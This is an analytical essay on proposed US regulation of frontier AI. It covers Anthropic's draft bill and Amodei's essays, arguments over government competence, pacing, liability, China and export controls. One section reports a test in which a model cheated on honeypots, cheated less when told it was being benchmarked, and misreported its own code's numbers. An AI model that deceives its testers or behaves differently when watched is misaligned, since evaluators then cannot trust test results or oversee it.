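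Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison also worked against Anthropic. Under federal occupational safety law, the government can obtain a temporary court order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. He wanted a similar rule for AI, under which the government would take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters might be irreversible. The government had already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, but without a proper procedure, and he believed this had damaged relations with American allies. He preferred a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court.

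Mowshowitz also did not accept the draft's incompleteness as an excuse. When a company circulates a bill, legislators treat it as what the company is asking for, so a weak draft can lower their expectations even if the company would welcome a stronger one.

### What changed in November

The November essay came out 45 days after the leak. The table compares its outline with the draft.

| Subject | October draft bill | November essay |
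|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking | Foreseeable, imminent risk above fixed thresholds, from three causes | "An unacceptable risk to the public", without figures |
| What the government could block | Release or use | Release, internal use or training |
| Who decides | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Government, through a well-defined administrative process |
| Outside checks | Evaluators who certify themselves and may take payment from the company | Tests by agencies or licensed organisations, plus embedded evaluators |
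| Pacing | No waiting period | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and capability thresholds or a computing cap |
| State laws | Overrides several kinds of frontier AI law | Federal law mainly a floor |

The biggest change is in preemption. The outline would also let the government act earlier and on broader grounds, and licensing would address Bullock's complaint about evaluators. However, a law could define "unacceptable risk" as $1 billion in damage, and a well-defined administrative process could still involve a court. Until Anthropic supports specific wording, it is hard to say how much stronger a law based on the essay would be.

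Critics might attribute the changes to the backlash or to the Democrats' victory in the midterms. Amodei writes that while Anthropic was turning the June framework into legislative language, its policy team was also working on the ideas in his September essay, and that this work took much longer because pacing was entirely new. The dates partly support him, since he had proposed embedded evaluators and pacing before the leak. His explanation fits the changes on preemption less well, because by Cimino's account the October wording did not fully match even the June framework, and the November essay favoured the states more than either.

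The change since 2024 is larger. That year Anthropic opposed enforcement before any harm had occurred, and by November 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a model before a company had trained it. Anthropic's reasons in 2024, that catastrophes were hypothetical and best practices unsettled, could justify changing its position as the evidence changed, but they also mean that its earlier positions are a poor guide to what it will support next.

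### Amodei takes the blame

In his post of 7 December, Amodei says that congressional offices had asked for the text and that he told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that the June framework was more than a public gesture. He says that Anthropic should not have packaged the language to look like a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad, and he accepts responsibility for both mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) emphasised that the team had exceeded its task, but in the full post Amodei does not shift the blame to his staff.

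He also says that he had not read the draft and that it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he writes, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047, and spent weeks in Washington discussing it with members of Congress.

This makes it less likely that the draft was part of a careful plan by Amodei to weaken regulation, but it is a poor defence of the company's lobbying. According to Cimino, the offices that received the text were already working on AI safety, so they were among those most likely to use it. They had no way of knowing that Amodei had not read it.

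Amodei denies that the draft shows any retreat from stricter regulation. He promises that Anthropic will support all five principles of the November essay, and will back state and federal bills or seek to amend them depending on how well they fit those principles. He is not sure the company will write legislative text again, and suggests that an informal framework, which lawmakers could adapt for their own bills, might work better. That would partly answer the objection to a company writing law. But he also plans to join state and federal lobbying himself over the coming months, so Anthropic's influence is unlikely to shrink.

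Amodei defends the October approach's requirement that an agency go through a process such as a court to block a model. Safety advocates tend to prefer a broad power to block models, and they may suspect Anthropic of favouring the courts out of self-interest. Amodei argues that the requirement can make regulation stricter in practice. An agency with arbitrary power has little reason to develop rigorous procedures and may approve products too easily, whereas one that has to justify its decisions to a judge will examine products more carefully. He attributes such insights partly to Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models.

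The argument is plausible, though Amodei gives no example of an agency that behaved this way. It supports making officials give reasons, but it doesn't justify having a court ignore the Commerce Department's expertise, consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use, or rule before the government can act. Mowshowitz's alternative would also make officials defend their decision in court, but only after they had taken the model down.

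## Whether government can judge when AI is safe

Amodei's defence of court review assumes that officials can learn to examine AI models well. Geoffrey Douglas, an analyst at The Patriot Post, doubts it. In the same article that asked who would benefit from Amodei's rules, he asks why the government would be any better than the developers at working out when AI is safe. His argument has five steps:

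1. More capable models are better at deceiving the people who test them.
2. The companies that build the models understand very little of what happens inside them.
3. Government officials almost certainly understand no more than the companies do.
4. An agency therefore has no sound basis for deciding how safe a model must be.
5. Under Amodei's plan, the agency could still stop a company from developing a model that fell short of its standards, without showing that the model posed an imminent danger.

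Douglas takes the points about deception and understanding from Amodei's September essay, where Amodei wrote that more intelligent models are "more capable of deceiving tests" and that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what goes on inside them. Douglas also describes the proposed powers fairly, since capability thresholds would work much as he says. The October draft bill, unlike the thresholds, required an imminent risk. Douglas poses the problem of standards as a question and does not try to prove that an agency could never set them.

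### Whether tests can catch a deceptive model

Some people who build the models share the worry about deception. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) relayed Axios interviews with at least 24 sources. One researcher said that if companies keep going until models are smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully." This is a prediction about future models, and tests of current ones have had more mixed results.

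*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 November, reports one such test. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An evaluator who announced the test would therefore have measured Fable 5.1's cheating about right but underestimated Fable 5.2's almost fivefold.

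Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on a wider set of honeypots. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, and peralice briefly wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. A few runs flagged by the automatic grader looked at first like grading errors, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers its own code used. The work took only a couple of days, the before-and-after comparison used a single honeypot, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

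These results support Douglas's view that a model can pass a test it should fail, but they also show that testers have ways to respond. Changing one line exposed the difference in behaviour, and a person reading the runs caught the lies, without needing to understand the model's internal workings. An agency could require companies to test under varied conditions and keep some of its own tests secret. But this method would stop working if models learned to recognise even a well-disguised test.

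Amodei also expects understanding to improve. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the models available would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If he is right, the ignorance Douglas describes is partly temporary, and pacing would give researchers time to reduce it. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough for superintelligent AI.

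### What officials know

Douglas is probably right that officials know no more than Anthropic does about what happens inside a Claude model. But a regulator also has to answer other questions, and the government knows more about some of them. A company cannot easily judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. For this reason Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, on a tool that detects dangerous nuclear questions. A regulator could also compare incidents across companies, whereas each company sees mainly its own.

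Outsiders can learn a lot once they have access. In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR used Anthropic's internal data, but explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement. A government agency could have a legal right to see such evidence even when the public could not.

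Conservatives' best-known argument against expert officials, made by the economist Friedrich Hayek in 1945, applies poorly to certifying advanced AI models. Hayek wrote that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, but much of the knowledge needed to certify these models does not exist anywhere yet. Leaving the decision to the market would therefore not mean that better-informed people made it.

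For the same reason, Douglas's argument does not show that developers should decide. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, a company that releases it is also guessing, and it has a financial incentive to guess that the model is safe. An official might lean toward blocking release, because the public would blame the agency for a disaster but would rarely notice a delayed benefit. Legislators have to choose whether to risk more unsafe releases or more delays to safe models.

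### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A regulator that doesn't know how to make AI safe can still require a developer to show that a model is safe, and then judge whether the evidence is good enough. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that they have controlled the main hazards. Inspectors can know less about a platform than its operator does, but they must be able to spot a weak argument. Under Amodei's outline, embedded evaluators could check whether a company's claims match what its staff do.

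This leaves open what would count as proof, and test results alone can prove little. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. A tester who sees 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such trials, and a model with exactly that failure rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which Fable 5.2 did not reliably do.

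A developer could instead argue that its model cannot cause serious harm, because skilled testers tried hard to draw out a dangerous ability and failed. This argument works for weak models, but not for a model that has the ability or can hide it. The developer of a stronger model could argue that its safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to cause harm, and outsiders could test this by attacking the safeguards. If the model might defeat any safeguard, the developer would have to show that the model has no harmful aims, which would require much of the understanding that Amodei says researchers lack.

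Douglas's objection is therefore most serious for the most capable models. An agency would have to block these models, possibly for years, if it demanded strong proof of safety, and pacing would become the pause that Amodei opposes. Accepting weak proof would mean approving models without knowing whether they were safe. Amodei's phrase "corresponding improvements in safety and security" does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

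Other parts of the outline demand less judgement. Enforcing the waiting period would require officials to recognise a much more capable model, but not to certify that it was safe. Enforcing a cap on computing power would mainly require them to measure how much companies used. Someone who accepts Douglas's argument could therefore conclude that the government should use blunter rules than the thresholds Amodei prefers.

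### What regulators knew about aircraft and medicines

Amodei compares his proposals to the regulation of aircraft and medicines. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model. Douglas answers that the government has decades of experience studying why aeroplanes crash and what drugs do to people. It has that experience now, but it had much less when Congress first gave officials the power to keep these products off the market.

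The Air Commerce Act of 1926 let the Commerce Department decide which aircraft were fit to fly. The Wright brothers had first flown 23 years earlier, and airliners would not carry flight recorders for another three decades. Much of the aviation industry supported the law because it thought passengers would not trust airplanes without federal standards.

In 1937, a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an antibacterial drug, without testing whether it was poisonous. The solvent killed more than 100 people. Federal law did not require safety tests, so inspectors seized the product for having the wrong name, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The company could then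 sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend.

The FDA could refuse an application without proving that the drug was dangerous, if the company's tests were inadequate or there was too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. The law called for testing by "all methods reasonably applicable", so the standard could rise as science improved. The FDA received this power in 1938, ten years before British researchers published what historians usually count as the first modern randomised trial of a drug.

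The agency used it against thalidomide, a sedative that damaged more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received the American application in September 1960 and repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, but she thought the safety data were poor and later worried about reports of nerve damage. When doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961, her refusals had kept it off the American market, although the manufacturer had given samples to doctors there. Scientists did not identify the protein through which thalidomide causes the defects until 2010.

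Congress tightened the law in 1962. Companies now had to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, and had to wait for the FDA to approve it, whereas before they could sell it if the agency didn't object. They also had to notify the agency before testing a drug on people. By then the FDA had nearly 25 years of experience and much better methods for testing drugs.

This history weakens Douglas's argument. Kelsey did not understand how thalidomide worked, and she knew no more about it than its maker did, but she could see that the evidence was inadequate. Such powers may still have drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and that quality did not improve enough to justify the loss. Other economists found that drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the decline was smaller,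 which suggests that the law caused only part of the American decline.

Certification has also failed when regulators knew too little. Britain certified the Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1952, and two of the aircraft broke up in the air in 1954 because of metal fatigue. The manufacturer had tested a fuselage for fatigue, but an earlier pressure test had accidentally strengthened it, so it lasted far longer than those in service. The FAA's worst recent failure was the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. An AI regulator that relied on the expertise of companies or their chosen evaluators would face a similar risk.

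AI differs from drugs in several ways that weaken the comparison. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was in a benchmark. The early drug disasters were also limited enough that regulators could learn from them. Inspectors recovered almost all the unused elixir, and the law changed within a year. Amodei fears that a first large AI failure could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, it would be unwise to wait for such a failure in order to learn from it.

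Speed is another difference. Kelsey held up thalidomide for more than a year, but an AI model would be obsolete after a year of review. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens by comparing political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. That slowness supports Douglas's case at least as well as Amodei's.

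The drug laws also offer no real precedent for stopping a company from training a model. The FDA can stop a company from testing a compound on people, but not from making it in a laboratory. Nuclear regulation is a closer precedent, because companies have needed a federal permit to build a reactor since 1954. But officials can examine a reactor's engineering plans, while an AI developer cannot fully predict what a finished model will be able to do.

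### Fear of a government that knows enough

Douglas mainly objects that officials would make mistakes, and Sacks's phrase "DMV for AI" suggests a similar concern. A different conservative objection is that government should not have the power to decide who may build advanced AI, however expert its officials are. Better tests and more skilled staff would address the first objection but could strengthen the second, because a skilled agency could use its power more effectively against companies the government disliked.

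Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives this fear some support. The officials who designated the company a supply-chain risk would have had a much stronger threat if they could also have blocked its next model. Administrations also care about what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A conservative who approves of that order might still worry about what a Democratic president would do with authority over training.

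The usual protections against abuse are published reasons, narrow legal grounds and judicial review. Each makes it harder for experts to act quickly on incomplete evidence. The Supreme Court strengthened judicial review in *Loper Bright* (2024), when it ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress wrote "an unacceptable risk to the public" into a statute without defining it, judges would probably decide much of what it meant.

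Amodei's outline addresses part of this concern by keeping the embedded evaluators independent of the government. The SAFE AI Act, which would use federal employees instead, would concentrate more power in the state. No version removes the danger completely, because someone must have the power to block a model. Without a law, the companies decide what to build, subject to lawsuits and whatever pressure the government can apply through contracts and trade rules.

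### What Trump said in November

President Trump spoke about regulation twice in the weeks before Amodei's essay, and his two statements seem to conflict. In September he acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but played down the need for his administration to check its development. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he worried about losing America's edge over China and said that winning would help address the risks.

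Trump sounded more open in an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, which Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported on 9 November. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not leave the United States a distant second to China. 凤凰网科技, summarising the Reuters story, added that Trump was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards but that it was unclear how far these would go.

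Ten days later Trump spoke to leaders of Pacific countries at a summit in Shenzhen, China. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News organisations disagree about what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has the same words and attributes them to White House pool reports, the notes that a few reporters share with the rest of the press. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist regulation" in an otherwise almost identical sentence. The Associated Press report *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also uses "globalist".

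The difference matters for Amodei's plan because a president who opposes "robust" regulation would probably veto most of the outline, while one who opposes "globalist" regulation might reject only international rules. "Globalist" fits the audience better, and Hürriyet Daily News notes that Trump has repeatedly rejected international governance of AI. But in every full version of the sentence, Trump goes on to reject "anything to control and stifle" AI, which could include a domestic law. IANS adds that he did not identify any bill or rule in the remarks in the pool reports. Trump spoke eleven days before the November essay, so he was not responding to it.

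His administration does use licensing powers over AI when the concern is China. Business Standard reports that the Commerce Department had just issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences for certain exports of advanced AI chips. The department would have to judge which customers posed a risk, but not whether an AI model was safe.

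### Republicans who want AI safety laws

Some Republicans would give the government more power over AI than Trump's Shenzhen remarks suggest. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The bill offers a practical answer to Douglas's question about competence by putting the programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has more technical expertise than a new office would.

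Hawley also worked with Democratic senator Dick Durbin on the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Sacks prefers liability to an approval regime, but Hawley evidently accepts both, as Amodei does. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte helped introduce the original FRONTIER Act.

Other Republicans have mainly defended states' right to regulate AI. In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise on the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and led the effort to remove the freeze. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop it. Florida governor Ron DeSantis proposed state rules mostly about children, chatbots and data centres, and argued that Trump could not override state laws by executive order.

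Someone can support child safety or states' rights without supporting federal control over frontier models. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia of Utah sponsored a bill closer to the subject of Amodei's essay. The 2026 bill, HB 286, would make frontier developers publish plans for managing severe risks and protecting children. Anthropic has promoted AI safety legislation in Utah, and the White House opposed Fiefia's bill.

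A few prominent conservatives want to go much further than Amodei. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. They share Douglas's doubt that anyone can yet judge whether such a system is safe, but they conclude that nobody should build it.

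Members of Congress who agree that a law is needed still have to settle how strict it should be. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported in September that this question was complicating Senate negotiations on the bill most likely to advance that year. The objections Gold described came from Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee.

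## Whether Anthropic could slow down without a law

Nothing prevents an AI company from slowing down by itself while Congress negotiates, as David Sacks pointed out within a day of the September essay. Constantin reported that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and pace the frontier, since they are the frontier, and said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". In his view, product liability and market pressure already give the companies business reasons to be careful, so they should act on those before asking for an approval regime or an antitrust exemption. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) took up the argument for the conservative site Townhall.

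Critics had already raised this objection after more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. One of the immediate criticisms, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was that the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the industry could, in theory, stop itself.

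Amodei answers that voluntary restraint does not bind companies that decline to take part. In an earlier essay, quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that the risks of AI would require both voluntary steps and government actions "that bind everyone". He and Sacks are partly answering different questions, since Anthropic may be free to slow down, as Sacks says, while the rest of the industry may still carry on.

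Sacks's advice could also raise an antitrust problem. Each company can decide by itself not to build superintelligence, but rivals that agree to hold back a product risk breaking the law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" for this reason. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed an exemption "so you can form a cartel". He seems to think either that a safety agreement would already be legal or that the companies don't need one.

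### A two-company example

Suppose two equally capable AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both its profits and its wish to avoid a disaster. A's score comes first.

| Amodei's assumption | B races | B paces |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A paces** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. If B paces, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law could end it by penalising racing by more than 2 points. Each company would then do better by pacing, even if it expected the other to break the law.

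Companies can sometimes escape the dilemma without a law if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company paces until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that breaks this arrangement scores 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. It gains nothing overall by cheating if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

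Such an arrangement is fragile in AI development. A company can race in secret, which is why Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. If AI systems help build their successors, one round of racing might also give a company a lead that its rival could never close, so the threat of later retaliation would not deter that company.

Sacks assumes different scores. If customers prefer careful companies and lawsuits punish careless ones, a company that slows down alone might score 3, while a rival that races might score 2.

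| Sacks's assumption | B races | B paces |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **A paces** | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Now A scores 3 by pacing and 2 by racing, whatever B does. Both companies pace, so a law would add only drawbacks. Sacks and Amodei could both accept this reasoning and still disagree about the law, because they disagree about the payoffs.

Sacks's argument depends on both changes to the first table. Suppose a company scores 3 by pacing alone, but its rival still scores 4 by racing ahead. Company A would then pace if company B raced, and race if B paced, so one company would slow down and the other would not. In that case Anthropic could slow down without a law, but only a law would slow everyone.

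### Whether restraint pays

Amodei's main evidence is how close the race is. He says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks.

Anthropic has some experience of slowing down without a law. In a post of 21 October, linked in the November essay, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that one was to delay the general release of Mythos, the company's most powerful class of model. Anthropic first had such models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partners, for defensive security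 work. Amodei wrote that the wait had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. He also said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

The release dates are public, but how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying is Amodei's own estimate. The delay also benefited Anthropic, since releasing a powerful hacking tool without safeguards could have brought lawsuits and angered the government.

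Amodei's own theory partly supports Sacks. In the November essay he describes "market-like forces" that reward responsible companies with better recruits, and sometimes with customers and good press, and calls their effects "very strong". He adds in a footnote that these forces also work, though less powerfully, for companies that are not in the lead. If so, a company that paces alone should score more than 0. But pacing means giving up speed, while a rival can copy a safety technique without slowing down much, so the same forces may be too weak to make up for the lost speed.

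Anthropic's rivals have not all behaved alike. On the day of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, Parekh reports. It paused without a law, which the first table does not predict. But a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Less than eight weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, METR found that Anthropic's own development had sped up, ABC News reported on 5 November. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, though a critic can also call it hypocrisy.

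Product liability should give AI companies the incentives Sacks wants. From 9 December 2026, European Union law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so people harmed by a defective program do not have to prove that its maker was careless. Amodei prefers a weaker rule that covers only a failure to take reasonable care. Someone who wants liability to replace regulation has reason to prefer the European rule, because it makes careless racing more expensive.

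Either kind of liability has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $15 billion, or 15% of the expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Liability can therefore provide most of the incentive needed to prevent ordinary accidents, but much less of the incentive needed to prevent the disasters Amodei has in mind. Mowshowitz also thinks liability is vital but insufficient, because "the incentives do not line up."

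### What Anthropic has done by itself

In the November essay, Amodei announced several voluntary steps, which he says show that Anthropic believes in its own principles. The table gives the likely cost of the main steps and how far outsiders can check them.

| Step | Cost to Anthropic | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January | At least six weeks, some of which the company expects to make up | Very little, since Anthropic has not named the model or given a launch date |
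| No general release of new frontier models until misuse classifiers improve | Later sales, because some launches slipped | Actual release dates, but not the planned ones |
| No use of a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days | Two weeks of the model's help each time | Nothing without access to internal records |
| More than 100 technical employees move to safety and security work | Fewer people building stronger models | Little, apart from what employees say publicly |

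Amodei emphasises the delay to pretraining more than any other step. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and says Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He also says no particular incident caused the delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, notes that the announcement came a day after reports that Anthropic would soon publish research on breaking encryption, but the timing does not show that Amodei's explanation is wrong.

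The postponement sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, far less than Amodei's description suggests. Both could be right, because a delay can reduce a company's sales and prestige without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives.

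Outsiders also cannot check whether pretraining would have begun in November, because Anthropic had not told the public when it planned to start. A company could announce a delay that it needed anyway, for example because its chips or data were not ready. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

The pause on releases is easier to observe. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic is waiting for better misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. Customers may not have noticed much, since Anthropic released new models in September, October and November, and Rojas points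 out that existing ones remain on sale. Rivals have kept updating their models, so a long pause would hurt Anthropic more than a short one.

The 14-day wait is the clearest evidence of how far Anthropic will go alone. Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer, and he wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long. Someone who accepts the first table would expect this, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma will take only the small steps that it can sustain. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic has not tried a 60-day wait and so does not know that it couldn't sustain one. Anthropic also decides itself which of its models advance the frontier and therefore trigger the wait.

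Of these steps, the security work may hurt Anthropic's competitive position the least. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. A company has good commercial reasons to do this whatever its rivals do. The staff transfer looks more harmful competitively, since several of Anthropic's most senior leaders in capabilities research are moving.

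The evaluators who already work inside Anthropic could check most of these claims by looking at training schedules, access logs and staff lists. Their checks would reassure only people who trust them, and Sacks has questioned whether METR is independent. A legal requirement could partly address his doubt by letting the government set standards of independence. This is an argument for at least one of Amodei's five principles, even if restraint turns out to be good business.

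### The same problem between countries

An American law could settle the dilemma between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could not bind a company in Beijing. If the United States and China replace companies A and B in the first table, American pacing rules look like the worst choice, which is to slow down alone and score 0.

Geoffrey Douglas made this objection in September in *AI: Between Two Monsters*, published in The Patriot Post. Douglas accepts that Amodei could be right about the danger and thinks this possibility makes the plan unacceptable, because the United States would have to hold back before it could know that China would do the same. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips, more action against smuggling, and better security around the models. Douglas answers that smugglers will get chips through anyway, that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and that China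 can steal the finished models.

He also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who argued a month earlier that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which would make a month 8% to 17% of the lead. Anthropic has said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses by October, eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class. That gap is consistent with Amodei's estimate, at least for that skill.

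Whether the United States can pace AI development without losing its lead depends on how much of that lead the rules would use up. Lifland's median estimates are that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would cause about two to five months of delay, depending on the capability. That would leave one to ten months of a lead of six to twelve months. The United States would stay ahead even in the worst case, but only barely, and the other parts of Amodei's outline could add to the delay.

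The subtraction assumes that China would keep moving at the same speed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a reason to doubt this. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and they may also steal algorithms and models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. A company that relied entirely on copying could never overtake the leader, though China also has capable researchers of its own. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the less of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

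### Export controls and Jensen Huang

Amodei answers the China objection by arguing that the United States should keep advanced chips from China, so that China gains less by racing, and use the extra time to negotiate. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei as claiming that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagrees with the first part and has shown little sympathy for slowing down. In May 2025 he called American controls on chip sales to China a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. That November he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race and complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations". He soon softened the prediction, saying China was "nanoseconds behind".

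Huang (2026) put the positive side of his case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, he wrote that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the country does best when the world builds its AI on American technology. He also wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and he defended open models as important to innovation and useful for safety research. He did not mention Amodei's proposals or any other limit on the pace of AI.

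Huang and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead, but their policies conflict. If Nvidia sold more chips to China, Chinese companies could move faster, which would make any American slowdown riskier. Export controls would reduce that risk if they held.

The hearing, which was about smuggling, produced evidence on whether the controls hold. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to the committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, and wrote in his statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling." *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American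 chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Douglas was therefore right about two of the leaks he named. That weakens Amodei's answer without refuting it, because controls can slow China even if they do not stop every chip. Smugglers have to pay middlemen and avoid detection, and they probably cannot supply the large clusters that frontier training needs as easily as a legal seller could. The leaks are also an argument for the stricter controls that Amodei supports. The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would make exporters verify where their chips are. That would help against smuggling but would not stop a Chinese developer from renting a chip in Malaysia.

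Senators of both parties want tighter controls, but they differ on AI at home. Scott described a race the United States could not afford to lose. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, said Congress needed to "rein in unlimited development" of AI and promised to fight for this in the next session. She also demanded that China not get the chips, a combination close to Amodei's.

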